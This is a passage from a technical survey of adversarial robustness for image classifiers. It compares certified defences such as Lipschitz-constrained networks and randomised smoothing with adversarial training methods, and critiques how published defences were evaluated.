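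Azimi, Prakash and colleagues (2026) test with a wider range of attacks in *QShield*, a defence that attaches a simulated quantum circuit to an image classifier. Most of their eight attacks climb the loss surface. DeepFool searches for the boundary, while Square Attack and One-Pixel, which looks for a single pixel to change, need only scores. The eight cover both searches, but again none works from labels alone. Two papers are too few to show how common either practice is, but they show that a defence can still appear in 2025 with no boundary search among its tests, and that an evaluation in 2026 can mix the families and still omit the kind of attack that defeated distillation without using gradients or scores.

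## What a defence must guarantee to be independent of the attack

Adding a label-only attack to the evaluation would fix one omission, but an evaluator can only run attacks that already exist. A defender who claims protection against both families and against future attacks has to prove a property of the decision boundary.

### A lower bound on boundary distance

An input is robust at $\varepsilon$ when its boundary distance $d(x)$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, and a successful attack only ever gives an upper bound on that distance. The defender needs a bound from the other side: a radius $R(x)$ that someone can compute and for which

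$$\|x'-x\|_p<R(x)\ \Rightarrow\ f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{for every legal input }x'.$$

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls such a radius a certificate. It can never exceed $d(x)$. If it exceeds $\varepsilon$, a correctly classified input has no adversarial example within the budget, whether the attacker follows gradients, walks along the decision boundary or guesses.

The norm $p$ must be fixed in advance, and the function $f$ must be the whole deployed system, including any rounding, added noise or input filter in front of the network. The proof must also hold against an attacker who knows the code and weights. The defence can use random noise if the defender draws it afresh for each query. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) assumes an attacker who has full access to the model but doesn't know the noise for the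 next query. This doesn't require a random seed that stays secret forever. A defence that relies on such a seed fails permanently once the seed leaks.

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, which is different from showing that it is correct. A model that confidently calls a cat a bus may have a large certified radius around that mistake. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and certifies at $\varepsilon$. *LiST* (2026), a paper on training certifiable networks, gives the resulting bracket:

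$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{true robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

If a defender certifies 41 of 100 images and the best attack leaves 55 correctly classified, the number of robust images is between 41 and 55, because 14 images have been neither certified nor successfully attacked.

In deployment, the defender sees only the received input, which an attacker may already have changed. The certificate still holds because distance is symmetric. If the label is constant within $\varepsilon$ of the received input, and the original lies within that distance, both get the same label.

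A model can also be robust without anyone being able to prove it. Adversarial training can move the decision boundary a long way without supplying a certificate, so the model's owner may have an attack-agnostic defence but can't yet claim one.

### Two blocked searches and a boundary that has not moved

Blocking both known searches is a weaker goal, and *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) shows how little it can guarantee. The paper proposes a contest in which defenders submit a model that distinguishes birds from bicycles, with a warm-up round in which the attacks are fixed. Two of those attacks change pixels. The Boundary Attack needs only the model's labels, while SPSA estimates the gradient numerically from its output scores.

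Brown and colleagues then wrote a defence of a few lines of code that they expected to stop both attacks. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.05 to the image, runs the network, and replaces the scores with a 1 for the top class and a 0 for the others. The noise shifts the boundary slightly between queries, so the Boundary Attack can't follow it. The 0s and 1s stay the same under small changes to the input, so SPSA estimates a gradient of zero. They argue this from how the two attacks work and report no measurements.

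We can check the argument on the small classifier from the first section, $s(x)=3x_1+4x_2-2$. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 on each coordinate gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.25. At $(1,1)$ the score is 5, which is 20 standard deviations from the boundary, so every query returns A with a score of exactly 1 and SPSA estimates a gradient of zero. Just past the boundary, at distance 1.01 from $(1,1)$, the defended model still returns A about 42% of the time, so a boundary walk that relies on single queries will repeatedly misjudge which side it is on. But at distance 1.1 the model returns B in 98% of queries. The defence does not move the adversarial example, and an attacker who has the code can delete the two added steps and follow the original gradient to it.

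Brown and colleagues note that this trick can't defeat the warm-up's third attack, which rotates and shifts the image. That attack generates its candidates by brute force, so there is no search to obstruct.

Published defences can show a similar pattern without anyone intending it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested CIFAR-10 models at $\varepsilon=8/255$ with PGD, SPSA and AutoAttack. The Adversarial Interpolation defence kept 73.5% accuracy under PGD and 73.0% under SPSA, but only 39.0% under AutoAttack. PGD uses the network's gradients and SPSA doesn't, but both can get stuck on the same model, so their agreement showed only that the model's robust accuracy was no higher than 73.0%.

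### Limiting how fast the score can change

One kind of proof limits how quickly a model's output can change. A function $F$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if

$$\|F(x)-F(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|\quad\text{for all }x,x'.$$

With two classes, the label flips only where the score $s$ reaches zero. If the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, it can't reach zero any sooner than $|s(x)|/L$, so that ratio is a certificate. In the small classifier, $L$ is 5 in the $L_2$ norm and the score at $(1,1)$ is 5, which gives a radius of 1, exactly the distance to the boundary. Multiplying the score by 1,000, the trick that left PGD with a gradient of zero, also multiplies $L$ by 1,000, so the certificate doesn't change.

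With more classes the relevant quantity is the margin, the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. If the whole vector of scores has constant $L$ in $L_2$, the gap between two of its entries can shrink by at most $\sqrt2L$ per unit of distance, and the certificate becomes

$$R(x)=\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L},$$

where $y$ is the predicted class. Everything in the numerator comes from one ordinary forward pass.

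Computing $L$ exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, so defenders use an upper bound, the product of the layers' constants. For a linear layer, the constant is its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any input. The product can be far larger than $L$. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4 and the certificate shrinks to a quarter of what it could be. This can happen across many layers of a deep network.

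Researchers get round this by building networks from layers that can't increase the distance between inputs, usually orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. The whole network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and training has to produce large margins under that limit. A large margin is evidence of robustness only if we also know how fast it can fall. Brau and colleagues compare two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 starts with a margin of 10.2 but loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07, while the constrained network has a certified radius of about 0.24.

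This approach has not been shown to work as well for transformers. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

The theorem is also about real numbers, but the certifier is a program and can have errors. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who formally verified a certifier and found exploitable errors in the reference code of GloRo, an earlier method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. The power method, a common way to estimate the largest singular value, approaches it from below, so stopping early gives too small an $L$ and therefore too large a radius. Certified models are still worth attacking because one adversarial example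 inside a certified radius proves that the code or the proof is wrong.

### Taking a vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing needs no limit on the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier $f$ and define a new one, $g$, which returns the class that $f$ gives most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to the input:

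$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Suppose the top class wins with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class has probability at most $p_B$, with $p_A\ge p_B$. Their theorem is that $g$ returns the same class for every change of $L_2$ length less than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If we know only $p_A$, we can set $p_B=1-p_A$, and the formula reduces to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.99$, the certified radius is $0.5\,\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx0.5\times2.326\approx1.16$.

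The proof imagines the worst base classifier consistent with the vote. An attacker shifts the input by $\delta$, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Of all classifiers that give class A at least 99% of the original cloud, which gives it the least of the shifted one? Cohen and colleagues show that it is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and that A's share then falls to

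$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

In the example, A still has 63% of the vote after a shift of 1.0, exactly half after 1.163, and a losing 47% after 1.2. Any real network does at least as well as this worst case, so the bound holds whatever the internals of $f$. It is also provably the best bound possible using the vote shares alone.

The bound is exact for the small classifier. Noise with $\sigma=0.5$ gives the score a standard deviation of 2.5, so a score of 5 is two standard deviations from the boundary. Class A therefore gets 97.7% of the vote, and the radius is $0.5\times2=1$.

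Smoothing, like the trivial defence, adds Gaussian noise to the input. In the trivial defence the noise interfered with one attack, whereas in smoothing the defender counts the votes and calculates how far any attacker would have to move the image to overturn them.

For a neural network nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
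2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on $p_A$ that holds with probability 99.9%.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, with the bound in place of $p_A$. Otherwise abstain.

A radius of 1.16 at $\sigma=0.5$ can be certified if no more than about 900 of the 100,000 copies disagree with the majority vote. With only 1,000 copies, no more than one can disagree. The radius is limited even when the vote is unanimous, because a finite sample can't show that $p_A$ is 1. At this $\sigma$, the largest possible radius is about 1.91 with 100,000 copies and 1.23 with 1,000.

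The guarantee therefore has a failure rate of up to 0.1% per run. That is fine for a test set, but an attacker can repeatedly submit an input that should not be certified to a live service. Each submission gets a new random draw, so a thousand submissions could bring the chance of at least one false certificate to 63%. An operator who expects this should demand much higher confidence, which Cohen and colleagues found barely affects certified accuracy.

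They point out that their faster prediction procedure also abstains when the vote is close, and that an attacker can make it close with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius. The attacker can't force a wrong label this way but may be able to prevent any label, which matters if the system has to act on every input.

The two proofs are closely related because both divide a margin by a limit on how fast it can change. One method builds this limit into the network. Smoothing gets it from the noise, since, as Brau and colleagues explain, $\Phi^{-1}$ of a smoothed probability is a Lipschitz function with constant $1/\sigma$.

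### Certified accuracy and its price

Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 on a sample of 500 ImageNet test images and certified 49% of them at an $L_2$ radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. Zargarbashi and colleagues ran smoothing with 2,000 passes per image at the much smaller radius of 0.14. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) got the best results without sampling in *LipNeXt*. They scaled a network of orthogonal layers to two billion parameters and trained a separate model for each radius.

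| Method on ImageNet | $L_2$ radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 100,100 |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 100,100 |
| Smoothing, 2026 | 0.14 | – | 56.08% | 2,000 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 1 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the networks differ. Smoothing from 2019 certifies more images at radius 1.0 than the best Lipschitz network of 2026, but needs about 100,000 times as many passes. Lipschitz networks are improving. The best earlier one in Hu and colleagues' comparison certified 14.2% at that radius.

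Smoothing takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image, and *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 validation images with 100,000 samples each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Later methods that clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) raised certified accuracy but needed even more computation. DensePure, for example, took up to 52 minutes for a single image. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained one network to denoise and classify each copy in a single pass. They report using 85 times less computation at inference on average than diffusion-based methods, with certified accuracy 5.3% higher on average across radii. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the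 sampling with a calculation on a locally linear version of the network, and claims a speed-up of nearly ten times. Before adopting it, it is worth checking how the proof accounts for the error in that approximation.

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce computation further by weakening the guarantee. Their method calibrates a test on a set of clean images, after which certifying an image takes one pass, plus 50 to choose its label. The method guarantees that, averaged over future inputs, the test approves a flipped prediction at most 5% of the time. This holds for any change within the radius, so it doesn't depend on how the attacker searches, but it guarantees nothing about any particular image. That is a serious concession in a defence against deliberate attack, because an attacker who can choose which photograph to start from may choose one on which the test fails.

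Radii in different norms are also easy to confuse. On CIFAR-10, the largest LipNeXt model, trained with extra generated images, certifies 55.8% at an $L_2$ radius of 108/255. An attacker who may change each of the 3,072 colour values by $8/255$ can move the image an $L_2$ distance of up to 1.74, about four times that radius. Converted to $L_\infty$, the certificate covers a budget of just under $2/255$, so the 55.8% can't be compared directly with the AutoAttack results at $8/255$.

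A certificate in any of these norms covers only changes that are small in that norm. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, describes smoothing as guaranteeing robustness to additive perturbations. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes most of its pixels, which usually puts it far outside the certified ball.

### When attackers can only send queries

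Given these figures, an operator might reasonably decide that certification sacrifices too much accuracy. The LipNeXt model certified at 0.14 gets 43% of clean ImageNet images wrong. If the weights stay on a private server and outsiders can only send images and read labels, a more accurate model that takes a great many queries to fool may be the better product. It would protect the way locks and passwords do, by making attacks harder. Each query takes the attacker time and money, and the operator can log queries and look for signs of a search.

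The argument is good, but it supports a narrower claim that holds only under conditions the operator has to specify. These include whether each answer reveals scores as well as a label, how many queries an attacker may send, and from how many accounts. The number of accounts matters because many searches are easy to divide among them. HopSkipJump estimates the boundary's direction from a batch of random probes, and no probe depends on the answer to another, so twenty accounts with 1,000 queries each can achieve much of what one account with 20,000 can.

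The operator also has to test transfer attacks separately, because a query limit doesn't slow down a search that runs on a substitute model.

Even a carefully worded claim of this kind can become false, because the query count comes from particular attacks and a better attack lowers it. With the same 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump got about five times closer to the original images than the Boundary Attack did, so an operator's 2018 estimate of the queries needed would have been far too high a year later. The attacker also needs to make those queries only once for an example that can then be reused or shared. If the weights leak, the query limit no longer protects the model.

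Brown and colleagues reject this standard for their contest. They want models that make no confident mistakes, rather than models whose mistakes are hard to find, and they require every defence to be open source. One of their reasons is that a model without such mistakes is also safe from accidents, which involve no attacker. A query limit does not stop a model from getting a photograph wrong by chance.

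An operator can still use both, relying on a certificate up to the radius it covers and on the measured number of queries an attack needs beyond that. The evaluation should report them separately, because the certificate holds as long as the model and the proof stay the same, while the query count must be measured again whenever someone publishes a faster search.

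## Training that moves the decision boundary

Certified networks misclassify many ordinary images, so most defenders do without a proof of robustness. They try to push a network's decision boundary away from the data through training, then use attacks to estimate how far it moved. The training methods below all change the loss, but differ in whether training can lower it only by moving the boundary or also by making adversarial examples harder to find.

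### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues put the attacker's maximisation inside the training problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst permitted version of each image, using this loop:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random point within the budget $\varepsilon$.
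2. Hold the weights fixed and run $K$ steps of PGD to raise the loss on each image.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, with their true labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Update the weights, discard the perturbed images and take the next batch.

The attack has to run again for every batch because its old results were computed for weights that have since changed. With ten PGD steps, one weight update takes 11 forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

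The classifier $s(x)=3x_1+4x_2-2$ shows why moving the boundary lowers the loss in the exact version of this problem. Within an $L_2$ distance of 1.1 from $(1,1)$, the lowest score is $5-5.5=-0.5$, so the worst-case cross-entropy is 0.97. Multiplying the score by 1,000, which stopped PGD, raises that loss to 500. Changing the constant from $-2$ to $-1$ increases the boundary's distance from $(1,1)$ from 1 to 1.2 and lowers the worst-case loss to 0.47.

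Suppose $(0,0)$ is a training point of class B. The move reduces its distance to the boundary from 0.4 to 0.2. The two points are 1.41 apart, so no boundary of any shape can be more than 0.71 from both, and training at a budget of 1.1 must leave at least one of them vulnerable.

On images, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at $8/255$ in $L_\infty$. Mądry's adversarially trained network, which is of a similar type, has 87.14% and 44.04%. Adversarial training changes both the boundary and the loss surface, since a network that keeps the loss low across a whole ball also has a flatter loss surface there.

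### A separate term for stability

TRADES, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, splits the objective in two:

$$L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)}D\big(f(x),f(x')\big).$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions on the clean image. The second penalises the largest difference between the network's output on the clean image and its output at any point in the ball. The difference is measured by $D$, usually the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The second term doesn't use the true label, so it rewards stability whether or not the prediction is correct.

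The constant $\beta$ sets how much clean accuracy the defender is willing to give up. Suppose two networks both give the true class a probability of 0.6 at the worst point in the ball, but on the clean image the first gives it 0.9 and the second 0.7. The divergences are 0.226 and 0.022. At $\beta=1$ the total losses are 0.33 and 0.38, so the first network has the lower loss. At $\beta=6$ they are 1.46 and 0.49, so the second does. Both networks classify the worst point correctly, so TRADES partly rewards a flatter output, in addition to any movement of the boundary.

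TRADES needs the same kind of inner search as adversarial training, so it takes about as much compute. On the same type of network as Mądry's, it has 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy, at a marginally smaller budget of 0.031. Its robust accuracy is about nine points higher than Mądry's and its clean accuracy about two points lower, though the method may not account for all of the difference. Rice and colleagues (2020) reached 53.42% robust and 85.34% clean accuracy by stopping plain adversarial training before it overfitted, though on a network twice as wide.

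### Maximising the margin

A fixed $\varepsilon$ sets the same perturbation bound for every image, although only some lie near another class. *A Perturbation Resistant Transformation and Classification System for Deep Neural Networks* (Dean and Sarkar, 2022) describes max-margin training (MMA), by Ding and colleagues, as an extension of adversarial training that sets the bound separately for each image to increase the average distance to the decision boundary.

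This is the most direct of these methods because it works on the boundary distance $d(x)$ itself. Let $m$ be the gap between the true class's score and the highest rival score, and let $x^*$ be the boundary point nearest to $x$. A small change to the weights then changes the distance by

$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial\theta}=\frac{1}{\|\nabla_x m(x^*)\|_q}\,\frac{\partial m(x^*)}{\partial\theta},$$

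where $q$ is the norm that matches the budget's norm. Raising the true class's score at the nearest boundary point therefore pushes the boundary away. In the small classifier, adding 1 to the constant raises the score everywhere by 1, and the slope is 5, so the distance grows by 0.2, as it did above.

The formula requires the true nearest boundary point, which no attack is guaranteed to find. If the search returns a farther point, training moves the wrong part of the boundary. Searching for a boundary point for each image also adds computation to training.

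Croce and Hein found that Ding's CIFAR-10 network classified 50.12% of images correctly under APGD with cross-entropy, but only 41.74% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss. So the method had moved the boundary, but by less than the cross-entropy result suggested. Ding's $L_2$ network, by contrast, had almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.5 (66.09%) as in the original paper (66.18%).

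### Penalties on slope and curvature

Some defences skip the inner attack, or make it easier, by penalising the shape of the network's outputs or loss near each training image.

A Jacobian penalty adds the squared size of the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the input to the training loss. Boundary distance depends on the score divided by the slope, but the penalty measures only the slope. Halving the small classifier's score lowers its slope from 5 to 2.5 without moving the boundary. Only the cross-entropy term penalises this change, rising from 0.007 to 0.079 at $(1,1)$. The boundary moves if training lowers the slopes while keeping the scores high.

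The penalty also measures the slope only at the training image, not elsewhere in the ball. It adds roughly the computation needed to differentiate through one more backward pass. The Jacobian-regularised network on RobustBench, by Chan and colleagues, kept only 0.26% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their method is unusual in that it trains the input gradients to resemble natural images, so this result doesn't show what a plain Jacobian penalty can do.

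A curvature penalty compares the loss gradient at the image with the gradient a short step $h$ away and penalises the difference:

$$\|\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2.$$

Here $z$ points in the direction that raises the loss. A small difference means the surface is nearly straight in that direction. Each update needs only one extra input gradient and the derivative of the comparison, which takes less compute than a long PGD search. The penalty acts on the loss surface and moves the boundary only indirectly. In Croce and Hein's tests, the better of two CIFAR-10 networks trained this way had 83.11% clean and 38.50% robust accuracy.

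Local-linearity training, by Qin and colleagues (2019), measures the worst departure from a straight line anywhere in the ball:

$$\gamma=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)\big|.$$

It follows that

$$L(x+\delta)\ \le\ L(x)+\big|\delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)\big|+\gamma.$$

This inequality connects the loss surface to the decision boundary. If the right-hand side stays below $\log 2\approx0.69$ for every allowed $\delta$, the true class has a probability above one half everywhere in the ball, so the label can't change. A defender who knew $\gamma$ exactly would have a certificate. In practice, a gradient search estimates $\gamma$ and can underestimate it, just as PGD can underestimate the worst-case loss. Once the surface is nearly linear, this search is easier than the one in adversarial training because a few steps get close to the maximum.

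Qin's network has 86.28% clean accuracy and 52.84% robust accuracy. It is the only one of 49 models whose original robustness figure AutoAttack did not lower. The original test used a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, which takes much more computation than AutoAttack.

Croce and Hein report results separately for each attack, which helps show how much of a network's apparent robustness comes from its loss surface. The table also includes two methods that train on single-step attacks.

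| Training method | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | All four | Fall from cross-entropy to all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 44.04 | 0.7 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 53.08 | 2.2 |
| Max-margin | 84.36 | 50.12 | 41.74 | 42.47 | 41.44 | 8.7 |
| Curvature penalty | 83.11 | 41.72 | 38.50 | 38.97 | 38.50 | 3.2 |
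| Local linearity | 86.28 | 55.70 | 52.85 | 53.28 | 52.84 | 2.9 |
| Single-step (Wong) | 83.34 | 45.90 | 43.22 | 43.74 | 43.21 | 2.7 |
| Single-step (Wang and Zhang) | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 29.35 | 29.7 |

All figures are percentages on CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ perturbation limit of $8/255$, or 0.031 for TRADES. The networks differ in size, so the last column is a fairer comparison than the robust accuracies. A large fall means the cross-entropy attack missed adversarial examples that other searches found.

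### How training can hide adversarial examples

Adversarial training minimises the loss an attack finds, which is at most the true worst-case loss. The network can therefore lower its training loss either by becoming more robust or by making the attack less effective, and the training loss does not show which has happened. In the extreme example of the small classifier with its score multiplied by 1,000, PGD finds a loss of zero when the true worst case is 500, so an optimiser relying on PGD would have no signal to change the weights.

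Single-step training is the most exposed to this. It replaces the $K$ PGD steps with one FGSM step, which reduces the number of passes from 11 to 2. The full FGSM step finds the exact worst case in an $L_\infty$ ball if the loss is linear, but the training objective does not keep it linear.

A classifier with one input $t$ is enough to show the problem. Let the score be

$$s(t)=1-6t+6t^2,$$

with class A where it is positive, and let the budget around $t=0$ be 1. The score falls as $t$ increases from 0, so FGSM takes one full step to $t=1$. There the score is 1, exactly what it was at the start, and the label is still A. But the score is negative between about 0.21 and 0.79. PGD with steps of 0.25 finds a misclassification on its first step. The gradient at the starting point isn't zero, and it even points the right way, but FGSM jumps over the region it should have landed in.

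FGSM breaks this classifier at a budget of 0.5, so an evaluator who tried several budgets would see the model fail at 0.5 and pass at 1. The model can't be robust at 1, because every perturbation within 0.5 is also within 1. Accuracy that rises with the budget is therefore a sign of a faulty attack.

When a whole network learns this trick, researchers call it catastrophic overfitting. During training, accuracy against FGSM stays high or climbs while accuracy against PGD drops abruptly to near zero, so a defender who monitors only the attack used for training sees steady progress. A precaution that takes little compute is to run a short multi-step PGD test on held-out images after each epoch and keep the last weights from before the drop.

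Single-step training does not always collapse. Wong and colleagues (2020) started each FGSM step from a random point and, with a much smaller model than Mądry's, reached 43.21% robust accuracy, close to Mądry's 44.04%. Wang and Zhang (2019) also used one-step attacks with a random start, but changed the labels during training too. Their network did not collapse completely, but its robust accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy is 59.09%, about twice the 29.35% it has under all four attacks.

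More steps don't rule out gradient masking either. Croce and Hein tested nine MNIST networks with $L_\infty$ perturbations of up to $0.3$. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy further than every gradient attack on eight of them and tied on the ninth. Accuracy on Mądry's network was 88.56% under Square Attack and 90.57% under APGD with either loss. An attack with full access to the gradient should do at least as well as one without it, so even this network has some gradient masking, though it affects only about 2% of test images.

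### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, tried to make the gradient less useful to attackers by training the classifier with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from rewards. The network chooses a class for each image and gets a reward of 1 if the class is correct and 0 otherwise. Half the time it draws the class from its own class probabilities, and the other half it picks one uniformly at random.

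A wrong guess earns nothing and so changes nothing. A right guess produces the ordinary cross-entropy gradient. With ten classes, an image whose true class has probability $p_y$ therefore contributes to an update with probability

$$0.5\,p_y+0.05.$$

The method amounts to cross-entropy training on a random selection of images that favours those the network already classifies correctly. An image classified with near certainty contributes about 55% of the time, so it contributes to around 1,100 updates over the 2,000 epochs that Zou and colleagues used. They trained their supervised networks for 100 epochs.

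The main result is for a 6-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, attacked using PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 7.0, 250 steps and a step size of 0.3. The supervised network classifies 5.00% of images correctly under this attack and the reinforcement-trained one 55.77%, while clean accuracy falls only from 90.74% to 88.50%.

To explain this, Zou and colleagues looked at the gradients along the attack's path. In the supervised network, consecutive gradients point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. In the reinforcement-trained network, the similarity falls to about $-0.2$, so one step often undoes part of the last. Its gradients are also about a sixth as long. They conclude that adversarial examples still exist and are only harder to reach. Their transfer tests confirm this, as PGD examples made on the supervised network reduce the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy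 to 8.29%.

They then added adversarial training to move the decision boundary as well, using the TRADES objective with single-step FGSM examples at $3/255$. Under APGD with cross-entropy, the combined network had 36.27% accuracy, compared with 24.87% for a supervised network with the same adversarial training. All figures in the next table are for the 6-layer network on CIFAR-10.

| Training | PGD, $L_2$, 7.0 | Transfer from supervised network, $L_2$, 7.0 | PGD, $L_\infty$, 8/255 | PGD, $L_\infty$, 16/255 | APGD, cross-entropy | Last AutoAttack column |
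|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.00 | 5.81 | 13.35 | 0.29 | 15.42 | 11.60 |
| Supervised + adversarial | 4.96 | 9.53 | 25.08 | 1.44 | 24.87 | 19.55 |
| Reinforcement | 55.77 | 8.29 | 15.76 | 4.18 | 16.71 | 11.96 |
| Reinforcement + adversarial | 48.63 | 30.88 | 38.49 | 8.49 | 36.27 | 32.41 |

The rise from 5% to 56% is almost no evidence about the boundary. An $L_2$ budget of 7.0 is very large for a CIFAR-10 image, enough to shift each of its 3,072 colour values by about 32 levels out of 255. Every change allowed by an $L_\infty$ budget of $16/255$ has an $L_2$ length of at most 3.48, so it also fits within the $L_2$ budget. Since the $L_\infty$ attack reduces the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy to 4.18%, its robust accuracy at the larger budget can't be much above 4%, and the 56% measured with the $L_2$ attack is roughly 50 points too high.

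Other results point to the same weakness in the attack. Raising the $L_2$ budget from 0.5 to 2.0 lowers the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy by only about two points, from 71.17% to 69.05%. An undefended supervised ResNet-18 still has 46.08% accuracy at a budget of 7.0, and a pretrained one has 67.61%. Zou and colleagues attribute this to smoother representations in deeper networks, but a saturated loss that stalls PGD would also explain it. Either way, if an undefended network still classifies two thirds of the images correctly under this attack, accuracy under the same attack can't establish that another network is robust.

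The theory in the study doesn't fill this gap. One of its bounds says that if the margin changes by at most $L_m$ per unit of distance, then after $\tau$ steps of PGD

$$m(x_\tau)\ \ge\ m(x_0)-L_m\|x_\tau-x_0\|_2.$$

This would be the Lipschitz certificate from the previous section if it used $\varepsilon$ instead of the distance PGD travelled. But it uses PGD's distance, so it protects the input only from attacks that move it no farther than PGD did.

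The combined network is more interesting because it keeps its advantage under stronger attacks, but Zou and colleagues give the AutoAttack budget as 7.0 without naming a norm. In $L_2$, the $16/255$ result would limit the combined network's accuracy to about 8%, well below the 32.41% they report. In $L_\infty$, a budget of 7.0 would let the attacker replace the whole image. The AutoAttack figures closely resemble those for PGD at $8/255$ in $L_\infty$, which suggests, but doesn't confirm, that the actual budget was $7/255$.

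The AutoAttack columns may be cumulative. In all twelve rows that Zou and colleagues report, across three datasets, the figure for FAB is identical to the one for targeted APGD, and the figure for Square Attack is lower. AutoAttack produces this pattern when it runs each attack only on the images that survived the previous ones. If it was run that way here, the last column is the joint robust accuracy after all four attacks, and the combined network leads 32.41% to 19.55%.

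The 13-point lead is evidence that the combined network's decision boundary did move, at least on this network and dataset. However, some gradient masking remains, since PGD on the combined network's own gradients leaves it with 46.91% accuracy, while PGD examples made on the supervised, adversarially trained network leave it with 22.56%. The lead also shrinks to about one point on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet), and clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 falls to 45.92%, from 57.64% with plain supervised training.

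Reinforcement training took about 300 minutes on one GPU, compared with 20 for supervised training. Training a supervised network for 2,000 epochs would help separate the effect of the random rewards from that of the longer training. Zou and colleagues ran no label-only attack, as their only query-based attack was Square Attack, which uses scores.

### The best listed results

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench was from 2024, and the table had no entries from 2025 or 2026. That model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at $8/255$ in $L_\infty$. On CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 classes, RobustBench's top model dates from 2023 and has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy at the same budget. Newer models not listed on RobustBench may do better.

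Bartoldson's model has almost 30 points higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than Mądry's, largely because it uses a larger network and more training images. The effect of data is visible in two adversarially trained networks of the same size. The one trained with a million synthetic images has 60.73% robust accuracy, and the one trained with 20 million from a better generator has 67.31%. Bartoldson's model used 300 million synthetic images, or 6,000 for every real training image. With enough data and computation, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 no longer lowers clean accuracy much, as Bartoldson's model is only about a point below the ordinary network on the list.

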